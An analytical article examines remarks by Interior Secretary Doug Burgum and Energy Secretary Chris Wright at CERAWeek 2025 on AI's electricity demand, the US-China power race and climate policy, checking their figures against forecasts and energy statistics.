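# Doug Burgum and Chris Wright at CERAWeek 2025: AI, electricity demand and energy policy

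## The conference, the two secretaries and their roles

In March 2025 Doug Burgum, the US secretary of the interior, and Chris Wright, the US secretary of energy, spoke at CERAWeek, an annual energy industry conference in Houston, Texas. Both had been in office for little more than a month. Together they led President Donald Trump's policy of "energy dominance", which means producing and exporting as much American energy as possible. Both said that the United States needs far more electricity to lead in artificial intelligence, a competition with China that Burgum calls an "AI arms race". They also attacked the climate policy of the previous president, Joe Biden.

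### CERAWeek

CERAWeek takes its name from Cambridge Energy Research Associates, a research and consulting firm that Daniel Yergin and James Rosenfield founded in Massachusetts in 1983. The firm's clients met once a year to hear its view of the energy markets. According to CERAWeek's own history, the meeting grew to five days and was named CERAWeek. The financial information company S&P Global now runs it. Yergin, who won a Pulitzer Prize for a history of the oil industry, chairs the conference and conducts many of the interviews on its main stage.

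The 2025 meeting ran from March 10 to 14. CERAWeek (2025) counted more than 10,000 participants from 89 countries, including 572 top executives, 84 ministers and senior officials, and 365 journalists. A full pass cost $10,500, or $9,000 for early buyers, according to CERAWeek's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A $3,000 pass covered a parallel program on new technology but not the executive sessions, and the organizers sold no online pass. People who did not attend therefore depend on reporters and on what the speakers choose to publish.

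Ben Geman, who covers energy for Axios, explained the event's appeal on *At CERAWeek, Mixed Responses to Trump 2.0*, a podcast from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. He described circles within circles, with interviews on the main stage, then closed meetings between officials and companies, then private dealmaking. In half an hour on the main stage, a cabinet secretary can reach the heads of oil companies, utilities and technology firms, as well as the foreign ministers who buy American fuel. Javier Blas, a Bloomberg columnist on the same podcast, warned that the conference can be an echo chamber where people agree on the obvious. The podcast's host heard shouts and whistles when Wright and Burgum took the stage, but given the audience, that is weak evidence of how persuasive they were.

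### Wright and Burgum

Like many in the audience, Wright came from the oil and gas industry. He founded Liberty Energy, which does hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, for oil and gas producers, pumping fluid and sand into rock at high pressure to release the fuel. He ran Liberty until he joined the government, and he also sat on the board of Oklo, a startup that designs small nuclear reactors. Liberty had also invested in Fervo Energy, a Houston geothermal power company (EnergyCapital, 2025).

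Wright cited this background in Houston. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Delivers Keynote Remarks at CERAWeek 2025* (2025), he lists nuclear, solar, oil, geothermal and natural gas as fields he has worked in, and says he was active in four of them until a few weeks earlier. He told the audience that he had since sold all his energy holdings, as the job required. He disparaged only solar among these fields in the rest of the speech.

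Burgum grew up in a small farming community in North Dakota, where he worked at his family's grain elevator. He later led Great Plains Software, which he sold to Microsoft for $1.1 billion in 2001. He then served two terms as governor of North Dakota, a major oil state, and ran briefly for president before endorsing Trump. His record as governor was more mixed than his 2025 speeches might suggest. He planned to make the state carbon neutral by 2030 and approved many wind projects, as well as projects to capture carbon from fossil fuels, according to Cipher's *CERAWeek revisited* (2025).

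Burgum's software career shaped how he talked about his department. Interior manages some 500 million acres of public land and more than 2 billion acres of federal waters, and it leases parts of both for drilling and mining. NBC Miami's *Trump administration sends a clear message to the oil and gas industry* (2025), a CNBC report, describes how Burgum called the companies that pay for those leases "customers" and the land part of a national "balance sheet". He argued that these resources are worth far more than the $36 trillion national debt. But in prepared remarks that Bloomberg obtained, and that appear in Energy Connects' *US Interior Chief Pitches Resources on Federal Lands as Assets Worth Trillions* (2025), he conceded that he could find no one in Washington able to tell him their total value.

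### The energy emergency and the council

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Such a declaration lets a president use special powers that Congress has already written into other laws. Trump told federal agencies to find whatever emergency authority they had and use it to speed up leases, permits and construction for energy projects. His order defines energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals, but not wind or solar.

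Whether there was an energy emergency depends on the kind of energy. Fuel was hardly scarce, since US oil and gas production had reached record highs under Biden, as Timothy Gardner of Reuters reported from Houston. But electricity could still be short, because a country can have plenty of gas and lack the power plants and lines needed to supply a new data center.

On February 14 Trump created the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body with Burgum as chair and Wright as vice chair. Most of the other members head departments and agencies involved in energy. The council advises the president on permitting, production, transport and exports, drafts a long-term strategy, and brings agencies and companies together. The think tank FDD described a broader mission of providing reliable and affordable energy at home and using American resources to project strength abroad, in its event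 notice *Powering U.S. Energy Dominance with Secretary of the Interior Doug Burgum* (2025). Burgum still chaired the council a year later, according to S&P Global's *US Secretary of the Interior Doug Burgum to Address CERAWeek* (2026).

The council has influence but little authority of its own. It cannot grant a permit, repeal a regulation, spend money that Congress has not approved or make a utility build a power plant. Burgum and Wright hold their legal powers as secretaries. Interior can offer federal land for drilling, and the Energy Department can approve exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping. But state regulators, regional grid operators and power companies make most of the decisions about which plants and power lines to build, so the two men had limited control over the supply of electricity they promised for AI.

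### The argument before Houston

Burgum had linked AI to electricity well before CERAWeek, in terms that need explaining. A plant's capacity is the most power it can deliver at one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Capacity factor is a plant's actual output over a year as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. A 1 GW plant that ran at full power all year would produce 8,760 gigawatt-hours; at a capacity factor of 35 percent, typical of a good wind farm, it would produce about 3,070. Comparing plants by capacity alone can therefore be misleading.

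Baseload power comes from plants meant to run around the clock, such as coal and nuclear plants. Dispatchable power is what operators can turn up or down on demand. Gas is the usual example, and wind and solar qualify only with storage. The two categories overlap, but a reactor that runs steadily all year is excellent baseload and may still be slow to follow a sudden change in demand. Load growth is the rise in electricity demand on a grid.

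At his Senate confirmation hearing on January 16, 2025, Burgum said, "Without baseload we're going to lose the AI arms race to China." Brown, McDermott and Dura (2025), in *Trump's interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more*, report that he wanted more baseload power from coal and other sources to supply data centers. Senator Angus King of Maine pointed out that North Dakota gets more than a third of its electricity from wind. Burgum replied that the grid needs more sources that run continuously, and that tax incentives for "intermittent" power had thrown the balance "out of whack". King's example shows that a grid can carry a lot of wind power, but not what would happen if every state did the same. Burgum did not say in his reply how much baseload would be enough.

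Burgum made a similar argument to the nation's governors at their association's winter meeting in Washington on February 21. Heather Richards (2025), in *Burgum touts Trump's focus on meeting AI power demand*, quotes him promising a "whole of government approach" covering production, transmission and exports. By then he chaired the new council, and the governors' states would have to approve many of the power plants and transmission lines.

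### The week in Houston

The conference took place amid concern over Trump's tariffs and the lowest crude oil prices in three years, Axios reported in *CERAWeek* (2025). US shares were also falling, and the S&P 500 lost 2.7 percent on the opening Monday.

- **Sunday, March 9.** Burgum and Wright dined with an international group of chief executives, among them the heads of the oil companies TotalEnergies and Occidental. One participant told Axios that there was a lot of discussion of the AI race between China and the United States.
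- **Monday, March 10.** Wright gave the opening speech, which the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright to Deliver CERAWeek Keynote Address in Houston* (2025) had set for 8:40 a.m. He also talked on stage with Yergin. At a press conference afterwards he held up and signed a new LNG export authorization, as Geman recalled. The same day Burgum gave a 14-minute interview about coal plants, gas prices and tariffs, Bloomberg's *US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum Talks Coal Plants, Tariff Impact* (2025).
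- **Tuesday, March 11.** Burgum spoke at a breakfast of the National Association of Manufacturers. He told its board members that the council was working on low taxes and "cutting red tape", according to Surface & Panel's *Burgum Talks Taxes, Permitting and More*.
- **Wednesday, March 12.** Burgum gave his main address over lunch. His calendar, in the Department of the Interior's *Luncheon Keynote Remarks & Dialogue with Dan Yergin* (2025), has it running from 1:00 to 2:15 p.m.

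The photo caption on the CNBC report dates Burgum's address to "Tuesday, March 12", but March 12 was a Wednesday. Both Gardner and Jason Plautz (2025), in *Burgum says public lands are 'national assets'*, place the speech on that Wednesday.

Burgum's calendar also lists private meetings. An invitation-only session on oil and gas, the Department of the Interior's *Oil & Gas EPIC (Energy Partner Informal Conversation)* (2025), was scheduled for Monday from 4:15 to 5:00 p.m. with 20 to 30 chief executives and other senior figures. They were to talk under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. A smaller session for mining companies was scheduled for Wednesday morning. ExxonMobil asked for a separate meeting that day between Burgum and its chief executive, Darren Woods.

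These papers are public because the environmental group Sierra Club sued the department for them. Robin Bravender (2026), in *How energy execs jockeyed for Burgum's attention*, cautions that they leave unclear which of the requested meetings took place. Similarly, the calendar entry for the oil and gas session is good evidence of who was to have access to Burgum, but it cannot establish that the session took place or what anyone said there.

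### Transcripts and press reports

Wright's speech is easy to check because two versions of it exist. The Energy Department published a text the same day, with mistakes that appear to come from transcription software. The text reads "improving the Delphi" LNG terminal, when Wright was approving one called Delfin. It also gives the benefit of Biden's climate policies as a few "hundreds" of a degree by 2100, when he said hundredths, which is ten thousand times smaller.

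*Chris Wright*, by the energy writer Robert Bryce, gives a second transcript, which he made from a recording on his phone. It corrects both errors and restores a line about next-generation geothermal energy that the official text lacks. In the key sentence on AI, Bryce's transcript has Wright derive unlimited demand for energy from unlimited demand for intelligence, whereas in the department's version he seems to derive it from itself. Bryce admired the speech and called it a powerful rebuke of Biden's policies, but his wording matches the official text almost everywhere. He missed roughly the first minute, so the official text is the only source for Wright's opening attack on his predecessor's remarks about LNG.

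There is less evidence of what Burgum said in his address. The Department of the Interior's *This Week at Interior March 14, 2025* (2025) mentions his trip and the enthusiasm he found in Houston but includes no text of the speech. The other sources are his prepared remarks and news reports that quote him a sentence or two at a time. Bloomberg Government's *US Interior Chief Pitches Resources as Assets Worth Trillions* (2025) was published at 8:19 a.m. Houston time, nearly five hours before the lunch, so its quotations show what Burgum planned to say. CNBC's report confirms that he made the "balance sheet" argument on stage, but his line that Interior, if it were a company, would have the largest balance sheet in the world comes from the advance copy.

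## The argument that leading in AI depends on electricity

Wright and Burgum gave different reasons for thinking that leadership in AI depends on electricity. Wright described AI as an industry that runs on power, while Burgum cited what China was building.

### Wright's case

Wright spent little of his speech on AI. In the Department of Energy's text, he comes to it only near the end, in about 210 of roughly 1,780 words, or 12 percent. AI was far more prominent in the conference program. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy podcast, Geman counted about 50 sessions on AI and data centers.

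Wright expected AI to produce "breathtaking results" in drug discovery and to speed up work on fusion energy. He said America must lead in AI because it would also transform national defense. The country already had the talent and the companies to win, he said, but "all that won't matter if we can't deliver the energy". He called AI "an energy-intensive manufacturing industry" in which more electricity produces more intelligence. He concluded that because demand for intelligence is unlimited, demand for energy will be unlimited too.

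The word "manufacturing" connects this passage to an earlier one. Wright had just said that expensive energy drives factories abroad, and that China now uses nearly three times as much energy in manufacturing as the United States. If AI is a kind of manufacturing, expensive energy might drive data centers abroad too, though Wright did not say so. The published text names China only in the manufacturing comparison. Wright spoke of an "AI race", not an arms race, and did not name an opponent.

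### Burgum's case

The Star's *Energy bosses shrug off DeepSeek to focus on powering AI boom* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reports that Burgum said in his Wednesday address that having electricity was "the only way we win the AI arms race with China", and that China was moving fast enough to suggest a serious cyberwar. Reuters' *Drill more, mine more on public lands, US interior secretary urges* (2025) reports that he wanted more transmission lines as well as more power plants.

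He also ranked the danger. In the CNBC report on NBC Miami's site, Burgum names two existential threats to the United States, an Iranian nuclear weapon and a Chinese victory in AI, and denies that global warming is one. CNBC paraphrased him here, but he repeated the point so often that its sense is hardly in doubt:

- **March 19.** Outside the White House he called the AI contest "a real existential threat" and said that China had been adding baseload power while America shut it down, as Anchondo (2025), in *Trump officials look to speed up permits after oil and gas meeting*, reported.
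- **April.** He named the same two threats at a conference in Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*.
- **May 20.** He told a House committee that solving those two problems would leave "plenty of time" to deal with rising temperatures. The exchange is in the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Interior Secretary Downplays the Risks of Climate Change* (2025).
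- **September 10.** At a gas industry conference in Italy he told reporters that winning the "AI arms race" is what will "save the planet". Schonhardt and Hiar (2025), in *Burgum: Losing AI race is more dangerous than climate change*, quote him only on AI this time, not on Iran.

Burgum made the argument most fully on the All-In podcast in May, where he described the "AI arms race" as "really driven by access to electricity" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He recalled telling the executives in Houston that the five biggest technology companies had arrived with $300 billion of planned capital spending to buy power, not to sell software.

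He also explained why the power industry was unprepared. In his 30 years in technology, he said, the tech industry never used more than 1 percent of the nation's electricity, because computers and software kept getting more efficient. The true share was probably a little higher, since estimates for around 2017 imply 1.5 to 2 percent for data centers alone. But his explanation raises a problem for Wright, because if efficiency held demand down for decades, it could do so again.

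### Efficiency and total demand

On the same day that Wright spoke, Ruth Porat, the president of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that data centers' workloads grew by 550 percent from 2010 to 2018 while their energy use grew by about 6 percent (quoted in Webb and Plautz, 2025, *Natural gas pitched as tonic for power-hungry AI*). By those figures, data centers did 6.5 times as much work in 2018 with 1.06 times as much energy, so each unit of work took about 16 percent of the energy it had taken in 2010.

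Total energy use is the amount of work multiplied by the energy each unit of work takes. In his conclusion, Wright mentions only the amount of work. Demand for intelligence could grow enormously while energy use stayed nearly flat, as long as efficiency kept pace, and in Porat's period it nearly did. Calling demand "unlimited" also leaves out price, because people buy less of anything, including intelligence, when it costs more.

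In January 2025, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a chatbot that reportedly used a fraction of the electricity its American rivals needed, and many investors began to doubt that AI would require so many new power plants. By March, the executives in Houston had mostly stopped worrying about this. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly treats sudden efficiency gains like DeepSeek's as a normal part of an industry that keeps growing. The economic argument for this view dates to 1865, when William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for new uses. But this "Jevons paradox" does not always occur, and Porat's figures show a period when efficiency nearly cancelled the growth.

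Efficiency gains did not stop data centers from using more electricity in 2025. Their use worldwide rose 17 percent, while total electricity demand grew 3 percent, the International Energy Agency found in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The power needed per AI task fell that year at a rate the agency calls unprecedented in the history of energy. But more people were using AI, and for heavier work, such as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The agency expects data centers to double their consumption by 2030.

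In *AI energy use*, the research group Epoch AI finds the same pattern in hardware. The energy efficiency of AI chips and servers improves by about 40 percent a year, while the power needed to train the most advanced models has been doubling annually. These rates imply that developers were increasing the computing speed of their largest training runs about 2.8-fold each year. Power use would have held steady only if that speed had grown about 1.4-fold. Wright was therefore right about the direction of demand, but his reason was too simple. That direction could change if spending on computing slowed while efficiency kept improving.

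### The forecasts and what happened next

It was clear in Houston that AI would need more electricity, but much less clear how much more. The main official estimate, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, was that data centers would use 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028. At the top of that range, they would use about three times as much as in 2023. The laboratory published the study in December 2024, under Biden. His energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, said in the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* that clean energy could meet the growth.

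John Ketchum, the chief executive of the power company NextEra, expected power demand to rise 55 percent over the next 20 years, after 9 percent over the previous 20, Webb and Plautz reported. That is about 2.2 percent a year, up from 0.4. He attributed only 17 percent of the increase to data centers, or about 9 of the 55 percentage points, so by his forecast America would need much more electricity even if AI stalled.

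Other forecasts were steeper. Jenny Yang, who heads power research at S&P, told delegates that utilities expected new data centers alone to add as much demand by 2030 as the whole of the main Texas power market. There was a good reason to discount such totals. Joseph Dominguez, the head of the power company Constellation, recalled that in 2024 technology companies had taken the same request to five or six utilities. If each utility puts that request in its forecast, one data center becomes five or six. (Dominguez thought the frenzy had eased by 2025, though not the interest.)

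Two journalists on the Columbia podcast, Blas and Geman, also noticed the doubts. Blas said some utilities in Houston had questioned the most optimistic forecasts, and Geman found that everyone expected demand to grow but that estimates of how much varied enormously. Their host, Jason Bordoff, recalled predictions from the late 1990s that the internet would consume half of US electricity.

The Berkeley laboratory's updated *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates consumption from the number of servers shipped, the power each one draws, and cooling and other overheads. It puts data centers' use at 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity consumption. This is at the low end of the laboratory's earlier range, mainly because companies received fewer AI chips in 2023 and 2024 than it had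 thought. The lower figure supports the skeptics on the starting level, but the central forecast still climbs steeply, to 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the total.

The laboratory's lowest and highest cases for 2030, 521 and 843 TWh, support Geman's remark about the range. If the servers that answer users' requests run at 30 percent of their capacity instead of 20, and draw correspondingly more power when idle, the 2030 figure rises by 133 TWh, more than two-thirds of the electricity US data centers used in 2024.

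Commercial forecasters have revised their numbers even more sharply. In July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF projected that US data-center demand would reach 194 GW in 2035, about 20 percent of the country's power (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). It had projected 106 GW seven months earlier and about 78 GW in April 2025. The rise suggests that builders' plans have grown quickly and that forecasts for 2035 deserve little weight.

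National electricity consumption is growing more slowly. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, expects it to rise 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). That growth is close to Ketchum's average and a real change after two flat decades, but it is far from unlimited. Smith and colleagues attribute about a third of the growth through 2030 to data centers.

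The strain is much greater in some places, so a country can have enough power in total and still lack grid capacity where a company wants to build. In Oregon, data centers' share of electricity use rose from about 3 percent to about 23 percent in a decade, and they account for 96 percent of the growth in the state's power sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026).

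### How much power China has added

Burgum's broader claim that China is adding power far faster than the United States is correct. The table uses totals from *US vs China*, an anonymous website that compiles official statistics.

| Capacity added | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW |
| 2025 | about 540 GW | about 60 GW |

Counts differ somewhat. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of 370 GW for China in 2024. But no reasonable source eliminates the gap of seven or eight to one. AI companies have also made this comparison. When Anthropic asked for faster permits and access to federal land, it compared China's 400-plus gigawatts with "several dozen" in the United States. Anthropic had an interest in the argument, but its numbers agree with the others.

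Most of China's new capacity is wind and solar. It added 356 GW of the two in 2024, according to Construction Briefing, and 434 GW in 2025, according to Tech Trenches' blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. Wind and solar also dominate the American additions. Because their capacity factors are low, comparing the electricity they generate is fairer. Even at a capacity factor of only 15 percent, the Chinese wind and solar plants added in 2025 would produce about 570 TWh a year, three times what all US data centers used in 2024. By comparison, EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) reports that the EIA expects total US generation to grow 2.7 percent in 2026, to almost 4,390 TWh. That is an increase of about 115 TWh, and the agency expects less than half as much in 2027. China may not use all of its potential output, however. The Centre for Research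 on Energy and Clean Air's *When coal won't step aside* found that the use of China's wind and solar plants dropped sharply in late 2024.

Burgum was wrong when he said on the May podcast that China had "brought on" 94.5 GW of coal power the year before, which he compared to 94 Denvers, or to California and New York together. China *began construction* on 94.5 GW of coal capacity in 2024, according to a February Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). Coal plants take years to build, so those plants could not have been supplying electricity that year. Finished plants may not add much either. A guest post for Carbon Brief found that new coal capacity in China has had no value for predicting how much coal power the country generates, because coal plants stand idle more of the time when clean energy covers the growth in demand.

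The mistake matters because Burgum used the figure to argue that the United States should keep and build baseload plants, including coal, since China was doing so. China's total additions were more than four times the figure he quoted, but most of them were the intermittent power he was warning against.

### Power or chips

If electricity determined who leads in AI, China should be ahead. David Fishman, a specialist in the Chinese power sector, told Fortune (2025) that the country's reserve margin, its spare capacity above peak demand, has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent. American regional grids typically keep about 15 percent. Some of the Chinese margin is wind and solar capacity that may be unavailable at peak demand, so the comparison probably overstates China's advantage. Even so, Fishman says China treats data centers as a useful way to use surplus power.

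China is nevertheless well behind in computing. *US vs China* cites a March 2025 sample from Epoch AI in which large AI computing clusters have the equivalent of 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 110,000 in China. The sample covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's clusters, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also concludes that the United States dominates the construction of AI computing, with its largest technology companies spending some $670 billion this year. In a newer comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the AI data center Huawei built with its own Ascend chips at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

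US export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers. IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S* describes the controls as a significant constraint on China despite its advantage in energy.

The evidence for the United States is more mixed. Nearly half of the 12 GW of data-center capacity that companies planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Transformers now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months. The Ohio utility AEP has paused new data-center connections. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* argues that countries able to bring power and computing together quickly are on track to overtake the United States.

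Epoch AI disagrees. It argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. One reason to agree is that the big technology companies can pay much more for power before a project stops making sense, because electricity made up less than 10 percent of their total costs, Dominguez said in Houston. Construction has also continued, and Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. According to Smith and colleagues, the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of each chip, currently constrains the market for AI processors. If so, extra power plants alone would not have given American companies many more working chips. Power shortages are delaying particular projects, sometimes by years, but they have not yet stopped the expansion as a whole.

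Wright said that talent and companies "won't matter" without energy. He is right that energy is necessary, but so are chips and engineers. Burgum's Houston remark about "the only way we win" can be read the same way. In May he made the much stronger claim that access to electricity really drives the contest. The record to late 2026 contradicts this, since China has far more spare power than the United States but far less computing capacity.

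Computing power does not decide who leads in AI either. *US vs China* cites a gap of only 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models in early 2026, despite 23 times as much private investment in the United States. Burgum's worry would become more serious if Chinese chips improved. Huawei can already make up for some of its chips' weakness by using more of them, which takes more electricity, but China can supply that electricity more easily than the United States can.

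## Wright's remarks on climate policy and the press coverage

Wright gave much more of his speech to climate policy than to AI, and most reporters did the same.

### Wright's case

In the Department of Energy's text of his remarks, Wright rejects the labels "climate denier" and "climate skeptic" and calls himself a "climate realist" who has studied the subject for more than 20 years. He says that people have raised the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air by 50 percent, and he calls climate change "a side effect of building the modern world". He says that building that world also more than doubled life expectancy, launched modern medicine and lifted almost everyone out of grinding poverty. He told the audience that "everything in life involves trade-offs", including climate policy, so a government should weigh what a policy costs against the warming it prevents.

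Wright argued that Biden's policies failed that test badly. He blamed them for higher electricity prices in a country where more than 20 percent of people struggle to pay their energy bills and about 10 percent had received a disconnection notice in the past year. He also said that expensive energy moves factories abroad without reducing demand for what they make. His example was Britain, which lost steel and petrochemical production to Asia. He said Asian factories emit more to make the same goods, which diesel-powered ships then carry to Britain. Economists call this carbon leakage. Wright said the benefit of the policies would be a world perhaps "a few hundredths of a degree" cooler in 2100. He called them "quasi-religious" and promised a more "mathematically literate" approach.

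Wright considered energy poverty a far more urgent problem. He said the richest billion people use an average of 13 barrels of oil a year each, while the other seven billion use 3 and Africans less than one. These averages are plausible, since they imply world consumption of 34 billion barrels a year, or 93 million a day, a little below the 101 million that the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2025) reports for 2024. If everyone used 13 barrels, the world would consume 104 billion a year, about three times the 34 billion implied by Wright's figures.

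But oil is a poor measure of what people lack. Wright's own example was the washing machine, which more than half the world still does without and which runs equally well on electricity from any source. In Pakistan, solar grew from 3 to 22 percent of electricity in four years, and the government cancelled shipments of LNG, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

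His point about smoke is harder to answer. More than 2 billion people cook and heat their homes with wood, he said, and the indoor smoke kills over 2 million of them a year. If anything, that death toll is too low, since the World Health Organization puts deaths from all polluting household fuels at around 3 million. Wright asked why this problem had no equivalent of COP, the annual United Nations climate summit. In 2024 his company, Liberty Energy, had created a foundation to bring cooking fuels to Africa, ProPublica reported. Bottled gas is much cleaner to cook with than wood, but a family in Malawi can switch to it regardless of what the United States requires of its own cars and power plants. Wright's complaint that climate policies stopped Americans from investing in oil and gas projects in poor countries is more relevant, though he did not make it in this speech.

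Wright's climate argument also supports what he said about AI. He predicted unlimited demand for energy and said the country would have to expand its power supply at "warp speed" without raising bills, which would be impossible without "a truly honest assessment of climate change". He seems to have reasoned that if extra emissions do little harm and the rules against them cost a lot, the government can drop the rules and companies can build the plants that data centers need. But someone could agree with him about the harm and still want more wind and solar because they are often quicker to build, as NextEra's chief executive said in Houston the same day.

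### Wind and solar as "roughly 3%"

Wright said that wind and solar supply "roughly 3%" of the world's primary energy, which is energy counted before losses in power plants and engines. He added that people often quote larger numbers because of a "thermal equivalent scale-up" that he considers unjustified.

The scale-up is a way of comparing a wind turbine with a coal plant. A coal plant turns about a third of the energy in its fuel into electricity and loses the rest as heat, but all of the fuel's energy counts as primary energy. A turbine burns no fuel, so statisticians can count either the electricity it delivers or the fuel that an ordinary power plant would have burned to produce the same electricity. The second approach is the substitution method. At an efficiency of 40 percent, a plant needs 2.5 units of fuel for each unit of electricity (1 ÷ 0.4), so 100 TWh of solar power counts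 as 250 TWh of primary energy (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026, *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*).

According to the Energy Institute, wind produced 2,511 TWh in 2024 and solar produced 2,112 TWh. Together they produced 4,623 TWh, or 16.6 exajoules (EJ) at about 278 TWh per exajoule. That was 2.8 percent of the world's total energy supply of 592 EJ. The table gives the same calculation for other years. The total in the scaled-up row comes from BIEE's *Energy Institute (EI): Statistical Review of World Energy* and is larger because the old method also scaled up hydropower.

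| Year and method | Wind and solar | World total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as delivered | 14.3 EJ | 580 EJ | 2.5% |
| 2023, scaled up 2.5 times | 35.8 EJ | 620 EJ | 5.8% |
| 2024, as delivered | 16.6 EJ | 592 EJ | 2.8% |
| 2025, as delivered | 19.9 EJ | just over 600 EJ | 3.3% |

The figures for 2025 come from DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Wright's "roughly 3%" is therefore correct by his stated method.

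ProPublica countered that renewables supply roughly 8 percent, more than twice what Wright claims. That figure uses the scale-up and covers more than wind and solar. The same edition of the review put all renewables at 14.6 percent in 2023, according to Down To Earth's *Fossil fuels still dominate global energy, with Global North leading the production*. Hydropower, scaled up in the same way, accounts for about 6 of those percentage points. Wind and solar make up fewer than 6 of the remaining 8 or so, and the rest includes biofuels, geothermal power and electricity from burning wood and waste.

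ProPublica was not answering the sentence from Houston, however. It was answering a broader claim that Wright had made to Liberty's investors, that *renewables* supply less than 3 percent. If he meant everything except hydropower, that claim is wrong even by his own method, because those sources delivered 33 EJ in 2024, or 5.6 percent. (ProPublica made a mistake of its own when it wrote that wind and solar capacity grew by 67 percent in 2023. Capacity grew by about 24 percent, and 67 percent was probably the rise in the amount added each year.)

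In June 2025, three months after the speech, the Energy Institute dropped the scale-up and began counting wind and solar as Wright does, but for very different reasons. It said the old method had suited a world that ran almost entirely on oil, gas and coal, and that the new one shows how much less energy a cleaner system needs to do the same work. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new*, a Carbon Brief article by Evans and Nam (2026), gives transport as an example. Transport uses 105 units of energy, nearly all of it from oil, and turns about 20 of them into useful movement. Electric vehicles waste far less energy, so replacing the oil would take fewer than 105 units of electricity.

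Wright cited wind and solar's 3 percent share of the world's primary energy to ridicule the idea that they could replace natural gas. The low share does show that they have far to go, but it overstates how far. It is also the wrong measure for AI, because data centers run on electricity. Wind and solar generated 15 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). When Wright praised natural gas, he gave both its share of the world's primary energy, 25 percent, and its share of US electricity, 43 percent. For wind and solar, he left out the share of US electricity, which was roughly a sixth in 2024.

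### "A few hundredths of a degree"

Wright did not show how he arrived at this figure, but a rough calculation supports it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. The United States emits about 5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year from energy. Suppose that Biden's policies would have cut this by a fifth, or 1 billion tonnes, every year from 2025 to 2100. That makes 75 billion tonnes in all:

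75 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C = 0.034°C

The likely range is 0.02 to 0.05°C, which matches Wright's figure of a few hundredths of a degree. But Biden's stated goal was net-zero emissions by 2050. If US emissions had fallen to zero in a straight line by then and stayed there, the country would have avoided about 310 billion tonnes of emissions and 0.14°C of warming. Wright's figure is therefore fair for a policy that achieves a modest cut, but too low for Biden's goal.

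This reasoning would excuse every country from acting. The world emitted 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from energy in 2025. At that rate, it would add about 2,700 billion tonnes by 2100 and warm the planet by a further 1.2°C. If those emissions were divided into 36 blocks of about 1 billion tonnes a year, each block would cause only 0.034°C of warming, and whoever was responsible for it could correctly say that removing it would hardly matter. Even China, which produces about a third of the world's emissions, could say that cutting its own by a fifth would prevent less than a tenth of a degree.

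Wright could reply that American cuts achieve little unless other countries make them too, and that leakage (a rise in emissions abroad caused by the American cuts) would undo part of them. Both points have some force, but they are also reasons to negotiate joint cuts or to charge for the carbon in imported goods, as the European Union has begun to do.

Avoiding even a small rise in temperature can also be worth a lot of money, because warming affects the whole world for a long time. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency under Biden estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide. At that rate, avoiding 1 billion tonnes a year is worth $190 billion a year. Economists disagree widely about the number. Much of the damage falls outside the United States, which matters if the American people are the only interest group that concerns the administration, as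 Wright said. But he gave no dollar figure for the costs or the benefits, and without one, his conclusion that "the cure was far more destructive than the disease" does not follow from the temperature figure.

### Critics and supporters

Mahyar Sorour, who directs the Sierra Club's fossil fuel policy, responded the same day in the group's statement *With Chris Wright Remarks, Trump Admin Commitment to Handouts to Fossil Fuel*, saying that dealing with climate change "is not a 'trade-off,' it is an urgent crisis". She argued that the country could lower both energy bills and emissions if it stopped expanding gas exports and invested in clean energy. If she is right, much of the trade-off disappears, but the statement includes no figures to support her argument.

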